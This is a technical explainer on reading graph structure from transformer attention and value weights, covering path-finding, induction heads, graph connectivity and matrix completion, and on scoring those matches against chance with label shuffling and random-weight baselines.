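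If the missing entries matter, the models should fail on specific pairs. Wang and colleagues therefore sorted the test pairs by how far the source is from a node with observed reachability to the target. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, repeated the measurement on many random 100-node graphs. They trained a one-layer, one-head model on all the edges plus paths for 10% of the reachable pairs.

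| Where observed reachability to the target begins | Paths correct |
| --- | --- |
| At the source itself | 92.6% |
| One step from the source | 86.6% |
| Two steps from the source | 63.8% |
| Farther away | 30.8% |

In the first two rows, M and V both support at least one good next move. In the last two rows there is no such move, and the model has to join pieces of different training paths. The path from 1 to 4 in the five-node graph belongs in the third row.

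A model with no information about which neighbor to choose can still reach 64% accuracy, because a node in these graphs has several neighbors on average and often more than one of them leads to the target. A lucky first step can also bring the model to a node from which the observed entries give the rest of the path. Success on these pairs is therefore no evidence that the model has worked out the missing reachability. The drop in accuracy also doesn't prove by itself that the low entries cause the failures, since pairs that require joined segments may also require longer paths, with more chances to go wrong.

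Wang and colleagues found much lower accuracy on these pairs in most of the settings they tried, including larger models with six layers and six heads.

### Why larger graphs are harder to read

Wang and colleagues reported the value averages only for 100 and 200 nodes, because they could no longer separate the groups on larger graphs. The main reason is that M′ and V′ both end with a multiplication by U, which has only 120 columns, so neither table can have a rank above 120. On a 500-node graph, the 500 columns of V′ all lie in the same 120-dimensional space. Training therefore can't set their entries independently, and raising the entry for one pair changes others. The limit also affects M′. On graphs with more than 120 nodes, nearly all the edges still had large entries, but the match was no longer exact.

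Attention also becomes less concentrated on the target in larger graphs. The head then adds a mixture of value columns, so the target's own column is only part of what it adds. A blurred V′ on a 500-node graph could mean the model hasn't learned reachability, or that it has stored it in a form this table doesn't show.

However, adding dimensions does not supply the missing pairs. On 300-node graphs, Zhong and colleagues increased the embedding size from 120 to 320, and accuracy on pairs two steps away from observed reachability barely changed, from 56.2% to 55.9%. This is as expected from the gradient, since training on this data lowers the entries for those pairs whatever the embedding size.

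### Choosing the graph to compare with

Comparing V with the true reachability matrix instead of the observed one can understate how well they match. In the five-node example, four nodes can reach node 4 in the true graph. Their entries in the value column for target 4 average 0.15, and the entry for node 5 is −0.6, a gap of 0.75. The observed matrix marks only nodes 3 and 4 as reaching node 4. Their entries average 0.9 and the other three average −0.6, so the same weights give a gap of 1.5, twice as large.

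A middling score against the true graph is also hard to interpret, because it could come from noisy weights, too little training or a poor way of reading the table. Comparing the weights with the observed matrix shows that they match what was in the data, and subtracting the observed matrix from the true one lists the pairs on which the model is likely to fail. So the template should be the structure present in the training data, under the same counting rules as the loss. For example, the source does not count as a node on its own path.

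Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, is an extreme case. Four blocks have 73 possible arrangements, which Wang and colleagues treated as the nodes of a graph. Every arrangement can be reached from every other, so the true reachability matrix is all ones, and no set of weights could match it better than another. The observed matrix does have structure, because the training paths never visit a state twice. In that matrix, 24 of the states have no reachable target other than themselves. These are evidently the 24 ways to stack all four blocks in one tower. The only legal move from a tower is to take off the top block, so a path without repeats can start or end at a tower but never pass through it.

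The entries for these 24 states were visibly lower in the trained V′, which Wang and colleagues count as a match. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the entries are low for nearly every target. Centering the rows would remove most of the pattern and leave mainly the higher entry for each tower as its own target. The low rows show that the model rarely moves to a tower, but they provide little evidence about reachability to particular targets. Blocksworld also can't test how missing pairs affect accuracy, since no test pair in this experiment required joined segments. All the models reached nearly 100% accuracy.

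### Training on two steps ahead

The derivation assumes that the model learns only from the next token. Zhong and colleagues studied what happens when it must also predict the token after that. This is a version of a method some AI companies use to train language models. They added a transfer matrix T, which turns the scores for the next node into scores for the node after it. At test time the model still writes one node at a time, without T.

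The extra loss can raise value entries that next-token training would only lower. Suppose a training path to target j visits node k′ two steps ahead, and the model gives k′ too low a probability. If T has a positive entry for the step from k to k′, the gradient raises V_kj, even if k is not on the path. T comes to resemble the adjacency matrix during training.

We can see this by adding nodes 6 and 7 and the training path 6→7→3→4 to the five-node graph. Node 3 is two steps ahead of node 6. Both 7 and 2 have edges to 3, so once T contains those edges, the second-step loss raises the entries for both in value column 4. The column now reflects that node 2 can reach 4, even though no training path to 4 moves into node 2. But the loss also raises the entry in M for a move from 6 to 2, which is not an edge. Zhong and colleagues call this spurious adjacency and show that the method can't easily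 avoid it.

They measured both effects in the simplified model on a 100-node graph, once with T fixed to the true adjacency matrix and once with T learned. "Teachable" pairs are unobserved pairs that, according to the theory, the second-step loss should raise.

| Average entry | T fixed | T learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V, observed pairs | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| V, teachable pairs | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| V, all true but unobserved pairs | not reported | 0.31 |
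| V, remaining pairs | −0.01 | −1.21 |
| M, true edges | 1.90 | 2.57 |
| M, false edges the loss should raise | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| M, remaining pairs | −0.01 | −0.11 |

With T fixed, the teachable pairs are 0.35 above the remaining ones, a little over half the gap for observed pairs. The false edges in M rise by only 0.17, compared with 1.91 for the true ones. With T learned, even the average over all true but unobserved pairs is 1.52 above the pairs with no path. Zhong and colleagues attribute part of this to errors in T, which includes links that skip intermediate nodes. These links aren't edges, but they point toward reachable nodes, so they help V.

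Wang and colleagues left out nodes numbered above the target, but Zhong and colleagues do not report doing so for their figure of −1.21. In a graph whose edges all lead to higher-numbered nodes, those nodes make up about half the table, so some of the 1.52 may reflect the numbering of the nodes. Zhong and colleagues also give no matching averages for next-token training, only a pair of images comparing the two methods on a 20-node graph with T fixed. With next-token training, V shows only the observed pairs. When the second step is added, some unobserved pairs also appear faintly above the background.

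The accuracy results come from full transformers on 100-node graphs. The two-token method developed at Meta, which Zhong and colleagues describe as mathematically equivalent to their basic design, raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.4% on pairs two steps from observed reachability and from 30.8% to 36.1% on those farther away, but lowered it slightly on the easier pairs. The gains are small, but they appear only where the missing value entries should matter, which a general improvement in the model would not explain. Zhong and colleagues' best two-token version feeds the true next node into the transfer layer during training and replaces T with a six-layer transformer. It reached 72.6% and 43.8% on the two harder groups and also improved accuracy on the easier ones.

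For these models, the observed matrix is no longer a sufficient template, because it omits the pairs that the second-step loss can teach. The expected table depends on both the training loss and the data, so a researcher has to derive it again when either changes. Both studies also link the weights to accuracy only indirectly. Neither tested whether editing an entry of V changes which node the model chooses, and Zhong and colleagues averaged weights from the simplified model but measured accuracy on the full one.

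## Query-key blocks: reading a causal graph from attention parameters

The graph in the path-finding models joined tokens, but a graph can also join positions. In a list of questions and answers, for example, each answer depends on the position just before it, whatever the question is. A head that follows such links needs scores that depend on position, so the graph should appear in the position-to-position block of the query-key score matrix.

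That block is hard to isolate in an ordinary transformer because the model adds token and position vectors together, and every layer adds its output to that sum. Nichani and colleagues therefore trained a disentangled transformer, an attention-only design that goes back to Dan Friedman and colleagues and stores each kind of information in its own entries of the vector.

### The disentangled transformer

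With S possible tokens and T positions, the vector at each position starts with S + T entries. One entry is 1 to mark the token, another is 1 to mark the position, and the rest are 0. Each head has a single matrix A in place of W_QᵀW_K, and its score between query position i and key position j is h_iᵀ A h_j, where h_i is the vector at position i. The head averages whole vectors, without a value matrix, and appends the average to the existing vector. With one head per layer, the vector doubles in length at every layer. A single output matrix at the end replaces all the value matrices.

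Nichani and colleagues mostly used 10 symbols and sequences of length 20. Their first-layer matrix is therefore 30 × 30 and splits into four blocks:

| | Key's token | Key's position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query's token | 10 × 10 | 10 × 20 |
| Query's position | 20 × 10 | 20 × 20 |

Every score is the sum of four numbers, one from each block: the four terms from the first section.

After the first layer, the vector at each position has 60 entries, which encode its own token and position, plus the token and position that the head copied from elsewhere (or an average of several, if the head spread its attention). The second layer's matrix therefore has 16 blocks, one for each pairing of the query's four parts with the key's four parts. One block links the query's own token to the key's copied token.

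### The equivalence theorem and its limits

Nichani and colleagues prove that for every attention-only transformer there is a disentangled one with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every sequence. The proof builds a dictionary matrix Z. Each column of Z is the vector that the ordinary model uses for one entry of the disentangled model. Before the first layer, Z is just [E P], the token embeddings followed by the position vectors. A head with value-output product V = W_O W_V extends it to [Z VZ]. At every layer, the ordinary residual vector equals Z times the disentangled vector, so the disentangled matrix for a head is

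A = Zᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K Z

For a second-layer head, the block that links the query's own token to the key's copied token is Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K V E, where V comes from the first layer. In an ordinary model, computing this block requires the weights of both layers.

The theorem also holds in the other direction, but the ordinary model then needs a residual stream as wide as the longest disentangled vector. For two layers with one head each, 10 symbols and 20 positions, that is 120 dimensions. A language model's residual stream is far narrower than the disentangled vector for its vocabulary and context length. The narrow stream caps the rank of A, as the embedding size did for the path-finding tables. Vectors that share few dimensions also overlap. Two random unit vectors in 30 dimensions typically have a dot product of magnitude about 0.18, so a strong connection for one token will also affect the connections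 of others.

The theorem also does not show that training finds the same solution in both designs. Gradient descent on an ordinary model changes W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O rather than A, so it may settle on different weights. The theorem does not cover feed-forward or normalization layers either. A clean block in a disentangled model is therefore evidence about what attention can learn, but only indirect evidence about any particular standard model. Language models have no predefined blocks, so researchers often use singular vectors instead.

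### A hidden graph over positions

In the training task, a fixed graph gives each position at most one parent, which always comes earlier in the sequence. Each sequence has a newly drawn transition table π, where π(s′|s) is the probability that a child has token s′ if its parent has token s. Positions without a parent (roots) get tokens drawn from the table's long-run distribution, and all others get tokens drawn from π given their parent's token. The last token is random, and the model has to predict a token drawn from π given that last token.

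The graph is the same in every sequence, but each sequence has a different table. A model can therefore store the graph in its weights but must estimate the table from each sequence.

Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers with one head per layer, starting from zero weights. Nearly all the entries stayed small. Three blocks grew:

- In the first layer, the position-to-position block approached the graph's adjacency matrix, with the child as the query and the parent as the key.
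- In the second layer, the block between the query's own token and the key's copied token approached the identity matrix.
- In the output matrix, the block that reads the tokens fetched by the second layer also approached the identity.

The same pattern appeared for a graph of pairs, a chain and a random graph. To measure it, they trained on 20 random graphs with 20 positions and 3 symbols, then applied softmax to each row of the position-to-position block. Parents received an average weight of 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054, whereas uniform attention would give them about 0.14. The block therefore strongly resembles the graph, but the average alone doesn't prove that the graph can be recovered edge by edge. It guarantees that at least roughly two thirds of the parents get more than half the weight in their row, but puts little constraint on the rest.

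### Why the true parents get the largest entries

The proof covers a reduced model in which only the position-to-position block of the first layer and the token block of the second are trained. All other blocks are fixed at zero or the identity. The first-layer block starts at zero, so each position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions. The second-layer block starts as a small multiple of the identity matrix.

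1. Raising entry (i, j) of the first block makes position i copy more of token s_j. If s_j equals the last token of the sequence, the second layer attends more to position i and pushes the prediction toward s_i. This helps when s_i is a likely successor of s_j.

2. The benefit, averaged over sequences and transition tables, comes out as

   g_ij = E[ Σ (π(s′|s) / μ(s′)) · P(s_j = s, s_i = s′) ] − 1

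   where the sum runs over all pairs s and s′, and μ is the long-run distribution of tokens. Up to a small error, one step of gradient descent changes entry (i, j) in proportion to a_ij (g_ij − ḡ_i), where a_ij is the current attention weight and ḡ_i is the attention-weighted average of g over row i.

3. If j is the parent of i, the probability in this formula is μ(s)π(s′|s). Then g_ij equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, a measure of how far their joint distribution is from what it would be if they were independent.

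4. If j is any other earlier position, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that g_ij is at most the average of two such quantities: the information between i and its parent, and the information between i and j.

5. Whatever s_j reveals about s_i has to pass through the parent's token. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that passing through an intermediate step can't increase information. The assumptions on π make the inequality strict here, so g_ij is largest at the parent.

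6. The parent's entry therefore grows fastest. This raises its attention weight, which makes it grow faster still, until nearly all the attention in the row is on the parent.

7. A root is independent of every position before it, so g_ij is zero and its row barely moves.

A chain with two symbols shows how large the lead is. Suppose that each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. For the position one step back, step 3 gives 0.64. The position two steps back still agrees with the current token 82% of the time, and g is 0.51. If training also includes an equal number of chains that repeat with probability only 0.1, some of these values cancel:

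| Steps back | g, repeats with probability 0.9 | g, repeats with probability 0.1 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.51 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The theorem requires a balanced mixture of this kind, in which the average transition table is flat. Even so, the position three steps back has nearly two thirds of the parent's value. After one training step, the block would show a false edge there, which only the feedback in step 6 removes. An undertrained model can therefore contain a blurred graph even without noise.

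Nichani and colleagues point out that the gradient works like the Chow–Liu algorithm of 1968, which recovers a tree by linking the variables that share the most information. The graph is therefore causal only in a limited sense. Its edges reflect statistical dependence, and their direction comes from the mask, which lets positions attend only backwards. If the real cause of a token were missing from the sequence, the same row would probably put the most weight on whichever earlier position was most informative.

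The theorem assumes that each position in the graph has at most one parent and that the first layer is trained to completion before the second, on the exact average loss. Under these conditions, the parent's attention weight reaches 1 minus a term that shrinks like 1/T. Because the other blocks are frozen, the proof explains which entries become largest within the unfrozen block, but not why training leaves the other blocks small, as observed in experiments.

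### How the blocks form an induction head

When each position's parent is the position before it, the three blocks together make an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts what followed them. In the sequence B A C A B A, the last token is A, which was followed earlier once by C and once by B, so the circuit predicts C or B.

Suppose the first block is large enough for positions 2 to 5 to copy the previous token exactly. Position 1 can only attend to itself. The last position's token is random, so that position has no parent and copies an average of all six tokens, half of which are A. Let the second layer's token block be 5 times the identity. The query is A, and each key's score is 5 times the share of A in what it copied.

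| Position | Token | Copied token | Score | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B | B | 0 | 0.003 |
| 2 | A | B | 0 | 0.003 |
| 3 | C | A | 5 | 0.476 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.003 |
| 5 | B | A | 5 | 0.476 |
| 6 | A | average | 2.5 | 0.039 |

The output block adds up the attention on each position's own token, which gives 0.48 for B, 0.48 for C and 0.05 for A. Counting by hand gives one half each for B and C. A larger second block would bring the model closer to those values.

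None of the three blocks shows an induction head by itself. The first only fetches the previous token. The second compares tokens for equality, as it would for any graph. If the first block held the adjacency matrix of a different graph, the same two identity blocks would look for positions whose parent matches the last token.

### Several parents

If a token depends on several earlier positions, a single softmax can't put nearly all its weight on each of them. Nichani and colleagues constructed a solution that uses k first-layer heads when each token has k parents. Head 1 copies every position's first parent, head 2 copies the second, and so on. The second layer then compares the copies head by head and attends most to the positions where all the copies agree.

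Models trained on three such graphs, two with two parents per position and one with three, reached this arrangement. The weights now had to start at small random values instead of zero, because heads that all started at zero would have received the same gradient and stayed identical.

This means that no single head should match the full adjacency matrix. In a graph with three parents per position, a perfect head holds a third of the edges. The heads also can't divide the edges arbitrarily, because the second layer could not compare a head's copies if that head held the nearest parent for some positions and the farthest for others. In this construction, the last position copies the parents of the next token instead of its own, so comparing the last row with that position's own parents would count a correct row as an error.

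There is no proof that ordinary next-token training divides the parents up this way. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, explain the main obstacle, which they call head collapse. Several heads can learn the same informative parent and leave others uncovered. They avoid this by changing the training objective so that each head has its own target, the transition probabilities from one parent with the other parents averaged out. These probabilities must differ from parent to parent. They prove that, with this objective and a suitable measure of information, gradient ascent on a single-layer model recovers the full adjacency matrix. However, only the position-to-position blocks are trainable, and the model doesn't predict tokens. The result is best seen as a graph-recovery method built from attention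 heads, and it provides little evidence about where a language model would put its edges.

### When the graph changes between sequences

Language rarely has one fixed graph. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) reverses the earlier setup by keeping the transition table P fixed and varying the graph. Each token depends on the token k steps back, and k is drawn anew for each sequence from a set such as 1, 2 and 3. The model must infer k from the sequence before it can predict the next token.

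The construction has three layers, and the first-layer matrix has two nonzero blocks. The position-to-position block is high for allowed distances and low for others. The token-to-token block holds the transpose of log P. Softmax exponentiates each score, which recovers the probabilities, and then divides by their sum. If the current token follows the tokens one, two and three steps back with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the attention weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each weight measures how well one distance explains the current token. The second layer averages these weights over the sequence, and the third attends to the token at the distance with the highest average.

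The position block in this model contains the edges of every graph that may generate its input, and no single sequence depends on all of them. If the block were compared with the graph behind one sequence, two thirds of its edges would look wrong even though the model is working correctly. The token block should be compared with log P, not P, and only after centering each row.

In *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) let the distance vary from token to token, in proportions that differ between sequences. Their construction uses the same logarithmic block in the first layer and requires the output matrix to contain the transition table itself. The table appears twice in one model, so a researcher could compare the two readings. D'Angelo and Flammarion report that the attention patterns and the transition table of trained models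 closely match the construction.

### Block sizes and partial matches

So far the position of a block has mattered more than its size. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026), the size determines which statistical method the model uses. The task is a chain in which each token depends on the k tokens before it. The first layer has k heads, which copy the tokens one to k steps back. For k = 2, the predicted matrix for the second layer is:

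| | Key's own token | Key's token 1 back | Key's token 2 back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query's own token | 0 | β₁ I | 0 |
| Query's token 1 back | 0 | 0 | β₂ I |
| Query's token 2 back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

I is the identity matrix over the symbols. The blocks lie one step off the diagonal because the key's own token is the candidate for the next token, so the two tokens before it must match the two most recent tokens at the query.

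If β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1, a key whose context matches in both places gets a factor of e³, or about 20. A match on only the more recent token gets 7.4, a match on only the older token gets 2.7, and no match gets 1, so the prediction mixes evidence from full and partial matches. If β₁ and β₂ are both very large, nearly all the attention goes to the closest matches. When the full context has occurred only once or twice before, the prediction depends on those few examples and gives almost no probability to any other continuation. Classical language models built on word counts had the same problem and solved it similarly, by mixing statistics from long and shorter contexts.

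Trained disentangled models with five symbols and k = 2 showed the predicted shifted blocks. In one version of the task, contexts that end in the same token tend to have similar continuations. In that version, the block for the more recent token was larger than the block for the older one. The paper suggests this is because a match on the recent token is more informative, but it leaves open which sizes would be optimal. For the same version, a model with every weight set by hand except β₁ and β₂ predicted as well as fully trained transformers did.

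If each sequence starts with a marker, the model can also attend to the marker, which adds the same small amount to every symbol's probability, much like adding a constant to every count. When different contexts had unrelated continuations, models trained with the marker attended almost only to it and to exact matches. When contexts were related, the models also attended to partial matches. Including a start marker can therefore change the block sizes a reader should expect.

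### Connectivity: a general rule or a shortcut

In all these tasks, the trained blocks followed the structure that generated the data. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where the same blocks can encode either a correct rule or a shortcut, depending on the training examples. The model receives a whole graph and must determine which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. Because the graph is different each time, the weights should encode a procedure for finding connected pairs rather than the edges of any particular graph.

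In their disentangled model, the input for each node is a marker for the node followed by its row of the adjacency matrix, with every node counted as its own neighbor. The attention has no mask, and it replaces softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero. Node names are arbitrary, so a model that treats all nodes alike can't prefer one name to another. Ye and colleagues prove, for nonnegative weights, that this forces every n × n block of each attention matrix into the form

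a I + b J

where I is the identity, J is the matrix of all ones, and a and b are single numbers for each block. In a one-layer model for graphs with 8 nodes, the matrix has 256 entries in four blocks, and eight numbers describe it completely.

The identity parts give two nodes a high score if they share neighbors, which corresponds to two steps along edges, and averaging the neighbors' own rows adds a third step. Each layer thus triples the reach, so L layers can connect nodes up to 3^L steps apart. Ye and colleagues prove that no nonnegative weights do better on all graphs. The all-ones parts multiply the two nodes' numbers of neighbors, regardless of which nodes are linked. In random graphs, this product is a good guide to whether two nodes are connected, since nodes with many neighbors usually belong to the same large component. It fails for two separate cliques, where every node has many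 neighbors but half the pairs are unconnected.

Which part grows depends on the training examples. The identity parts can't explain a connected pair beyond the model's reach, so training on such pairs strengthens the all-ones parts. Training on disconnected graphs weakens the all-ones parts, because they predict links that don't exist. Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model from random weights on graphs with 8 nodes and measured each part's share of the matrix's squared size. Both shares rose for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps, after which the identity share kept growing and the all-ones share shrank. When they removed all training graphs with connected nodes more than 3 steps apart, the identity share rose to nearly 100%. Adding some of those graphs back did little harm as long as the identity share stayed above about 90%, where the model was still perfect on a test with two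 separate chains. Restricting the training set further, to graphs with distances of at most 2, made the model worse because it then failed on chains one step longer.

The shares are only approximately separate because I and J both have ones on the diagonal. For 8 nodes, the cosine between them is 0.35. Centering each row by subtracting its mean is harmless for a softmax score table, but in this model it would erase the all-ones parts and hide the shortcut.

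### An algorithm read from linear attention

Without softmax or any other nonlinear step on the scores, attention is just a product of matrices, and a researcher can substitute the blocks into the formula and read off what a layer computes. Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, did this for matrix completion. They hid the lower right part of a matrix and trained a model to fill it in:

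```
[ A  C ]
[ B  ? ]
```

The visible parts determine the missing one because the complete matrix has no higher rank than A. In the main experiments, A was 18 × 18 and the missing part was 2 × 2.

Lutz and colleagues removed heads and rounded the weights step by step, checking that the loss stayed low. One head per layer was enough. Its query-key product was then nearly α₁ times the identity on the first 18 columns and zero on the last 2. Its value-output product was nearly diagonal as well, with one number α₂ for the first 18 columns and another, α₃, for the last 2. With these blocks, a layer adds the following to the four parts:

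| Part | What the layer adds |
| --- | --- |
| A | α₁α₂ A AᵀA |
| B | α₁α₂ B AᵀA |
| C | α₁α₃ A AᵀC |
| missing part | α₁α₃ B AᵀC |

The changes to A shrink its large singular values more than its small ones, which makes the problem easier for the next layer. The last row builds up the answer. The three numbers differ between layers, but their products scale with one over the square of A's largest singular value.

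The extracted procedure reproduced the activations of every layer with an error below 0.0006, measured as the squared difference relative to the size of the matrix. This is better evidence than a visual match between blocks because it tests what the blocks compute together. However, the diagonal pattern came from a simplification procedure, and the loss check shows that the simplified model works but not that every discarded weight was unused.

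Other researchers assume values for the blocks. In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) fix all blocks but one so that a linear-attention layer performs a step of gradient descent on a regression problem. They also run separate experiments in which all weights are trainable, and the results suggest that the blocks they had fixed end up close to the assumed values.

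### Evidence from standard transformers

Four of these studies also trained standard transformers, which have an additive residual stream, but each made a narrower comparison for them than for the simplified models.

| Task | What the comparison with standard models used |
| --- | --- |
| One hidden parent | Average attention pattern over 1,024 sequences |
| Distance varies by sequence | Attention maps and prediction quality |
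| Two-token contexts | Attention patterns and prediction quality |
| Connectivity | Accuracy on new kinds of graphs |

For the hidden-parent task, Nichani and colleagues used random, fixed embeddings in 30 dimensions and put a feed-forward layer between the two attention layers. The average attention pattern was again close to the adjacency matrix. The one difference was that, for the random graph, positions without a parent attended to the first token, whereas the disentangled model spreads their attention evenly. In the study with varying distances, the hand-built three-layer model matched both kinds of trained model, and two-layer models failed. The standard model for two-token contexts had 64 dimensions, normalization and a feed-forward layer, and showed the same two stages of copying and matching.

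The connectivity results are the most practical. A standard two-layer model trained on random 20-node graphs was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but it got almost no graphs entirely right when they consisted of two 10-node chains. The longest distance in those chains is 9, which two layers can handle. Training only on graphs with distances up to 9 fixed the problem for chains and helped with cliques. The theory of blocks predicted this fix, although nobody had read the model's blocks.

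These comparisons of behavior and attention patterns support the claim that standard models reach similar solutions. They don't show that the product Zᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K Z, computed from a standard model's weights, contains a clean adjacency matrix or identity block.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyze the weights more directly. They study attention-only transformers with separate query, key, value and output matrices and an additive residual stream, on a family of tasks that includes induction and n-grams. They prove that if the weights start as a combination of a few basis matrices, gradient descent keeps them in that form. This again follows from symmetry, since relabeling the tokens leaves these tasks unchanged. Each basis matrix represents a simple operation, such as matching a token with itself, matching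 it with an associated token, or shifting back by one position. In later layers, the basis matrices are combined with the value-output products of earlier heads, as in the dictionary Z. The theorem doesn't show that weights starting elsewhere move toward this form, though experiments suggest that they do.

Musat and colleagues also found that several different circuits can solve the same induction task, and that the starting weights determine which one a model learns, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. So two models trained on the same data with equal accuracy can have different blocks. If a block doesn't match the expected template, the model may have learned another circuit, as happens with transformers trained to invert permutations.

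## Scoring a match and ruling out chance

Trained weights never equal their template exactly, so whether they match depends on how the resemblance is scored and how high the score would be by chance. It also depends on when the researcher chose the template, because someone who inspects the weights first can usually find something in the task that resembles them. Trying a graph and its transpose, with and without centering, on 12 heads makes 48 comparisons, and the best of 48 will look good even in random weights. The researcher should write down the predicted matrix, including its orientation, block and the sign of its entries, before inspecting the weights.

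The predictions so far have come from a hand construction, a gradient calculation and a statistic of the training data. Nichani and colleagues' hand construction, with one head per parent, shows weights that would solve the task but not that training finds them. The gradient of a value entry in the path-finding model predicts what training does, at least in a simplified model. The observed reachability matrix is a statistic that anyone with the training data can compute. Gradient calculations often end in such a statistic, so researchers can use them to choose which of many possible statistics to use.

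### Five scores on one matrix

Let the task be the chain 1→2→3→4. The template has a 1 in row i, column j for an edge from i to j. Suppose training produced the scores in the middle:

```
Template       Trained scores    Rows centered
[ 0 1 0 0 ]    [ 0 4 0 0 ]       [ -1  3 -1 -1 ]
[ 0 0 1 0 ]    [ 2 0 4 2 ]       [  0 -2  2  0 ]
[ 0 0 0 1 ]    [ 1 0 3 4 ]       [ -1 -2  1  2 ]
[ 0 0 0 0 ]    [ 7 6 6 5 ]       [  1  0  0 -1 ]
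```

The average gap is the mean of the entries on edges minus the mean of all the others. It is in the same units as the attention scores, so doubling the weights doubles it. A single very large entry can also produce a gap by itself.

Ranking accuracy, usually called AUC, is the share of pairs of one edge and one non-edge in which the edge has the larger entry, with ties counting half. It doesn't measure how much larger the edge's entry is. It can also make a reading look better than it is when edges are rare. In a graph with 500 nodes and 1,000 edges, an AUC of 0.99 means that, on average, about 2,500 non-edges outrank each edge.

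Cosine similarity multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the matrices' sizes, where a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying either matrix by a positive number doesn't change the result, but adding a constant to every entry can. A matrix filled with a single positive number has a cosine similarity of 0.43 with this template.

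Correlation is the cosine similarity between two matrices after subtracting each matrix's overall mean. This removes an offset shared by all entries, but not one that differs between rows.

The last score is the error that remains after scaling the template to fit the weights. One finds the number c that brings c times the template closest to the weights, subtracts the scaled template, and reports the squared size of the remainder as a share of the weights' squared size. This share is always 1 minus the squared cosine, so the fit adds only the value of c to what the cosine already gives.

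| Score | Raw | Both matrices row-centered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average gap | 1.54 | 2.87 |
| AUC | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Correlation | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Cosine | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Error after fitting a scale | 77% | 32% |

Node 4 has no outgoing edge, but its row has a large offset that puts all four of its entries above every edge. The offset doesn't affect the softmax, and centering removes it. Both matrices then have a mean of zero, so correlation and cosine are equal. The fitted c is 3.1, meaning that an edge's entry exceeds the rest of its row by 3.1 on average, enough to multiply its attention by about 22. Even with a perfect ranking, about a third of the squared size doesn't fit the template.

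### Shuffled labels

To find out what scores chance would give, one can shuffle the template's node labels, reordering its rows and columns together, and recompute the score. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes this procedure, which Mantel introduced in 1967 for comparing tables of distances. The p-value is the share of labelings, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true one.

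Four nodes can be labeled in 24 ways. On the centered matrix, the true labeling scores highest, with a correlation of 0.82. The next-best labelings keep two of the three edges and score 0.71. The p-value is therefore 1/24, or 0.042, the lowest possible for a four-node chain however clean the weights are. Drawing thousands of random shuffles wouldn't lower it, because about one in 24 would reproduce the true labeling. On the raw matrix, six of the 24 labelings, including the true one, score at least as high as the true labeling, so the p-value rises to 0.25.

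Symmetry raises the smallest possible p-value. In a ring of four nodes with edges all pointing the same way around, four of the 24 labelings give the same graph, so the p-value can't go below 1/6. With ten nodes and no symmetry, there are 3.6 million labelings, so the minimum is too small to matter.

An ordinary significance test on the 16 centered entries would give a p-value of about 0.0001, but this would be wrong because the test treats the entries as independent. Entries in the same row share a query, and entries in the same column share a key. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a brain-imaging study, makes the same point about tables of similarities, where each item affects all of its pairings, and also tests by shuffling labels. The problem grows with the vocabulary. For 3,000 tokens and a head of size 64, the score matrix has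 9 million entries, but the head computes them from only 384,000 numbers. If the entries were treated as independent, a correlation of 0.002 would appear to be six standard errors from zero.

Shuffling is fair only if the labels are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. In ALPINE's graphs every edge leads to a higher-numbered node, so a model that had learned only the numbering would score higher than most shuffles. The null graphs should therefore follow the same rule. For the four-node chain, there are 20 ways to place three edges among the six allowed pairs, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20. A similar restriction applies to positions under a mask. For words, one option is to shuffle only among words of similar frequency. *Through the Looking Glass*, an article on eye tracking and language models, recommends restricted shuffles that respect how the experiment produced the data.

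### Other null comparisons

Shuffled labels show whether the weights fit this graph better than the same graph with other names, but not whether training produced the fit. To test that, a researcher can score untrained weights too. Trained weights sometimes don't clearly beat them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper trained simple classifiers on the activations of BERT, a text model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

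Much of the structure was already in the input. In a second experiment, the paper predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of a small model from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. The token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and they still explained 38% after passing through randomized layers. The trained layers did better than the randomized ones by the end, but most of what a classifier could find in them did not depend on their training.

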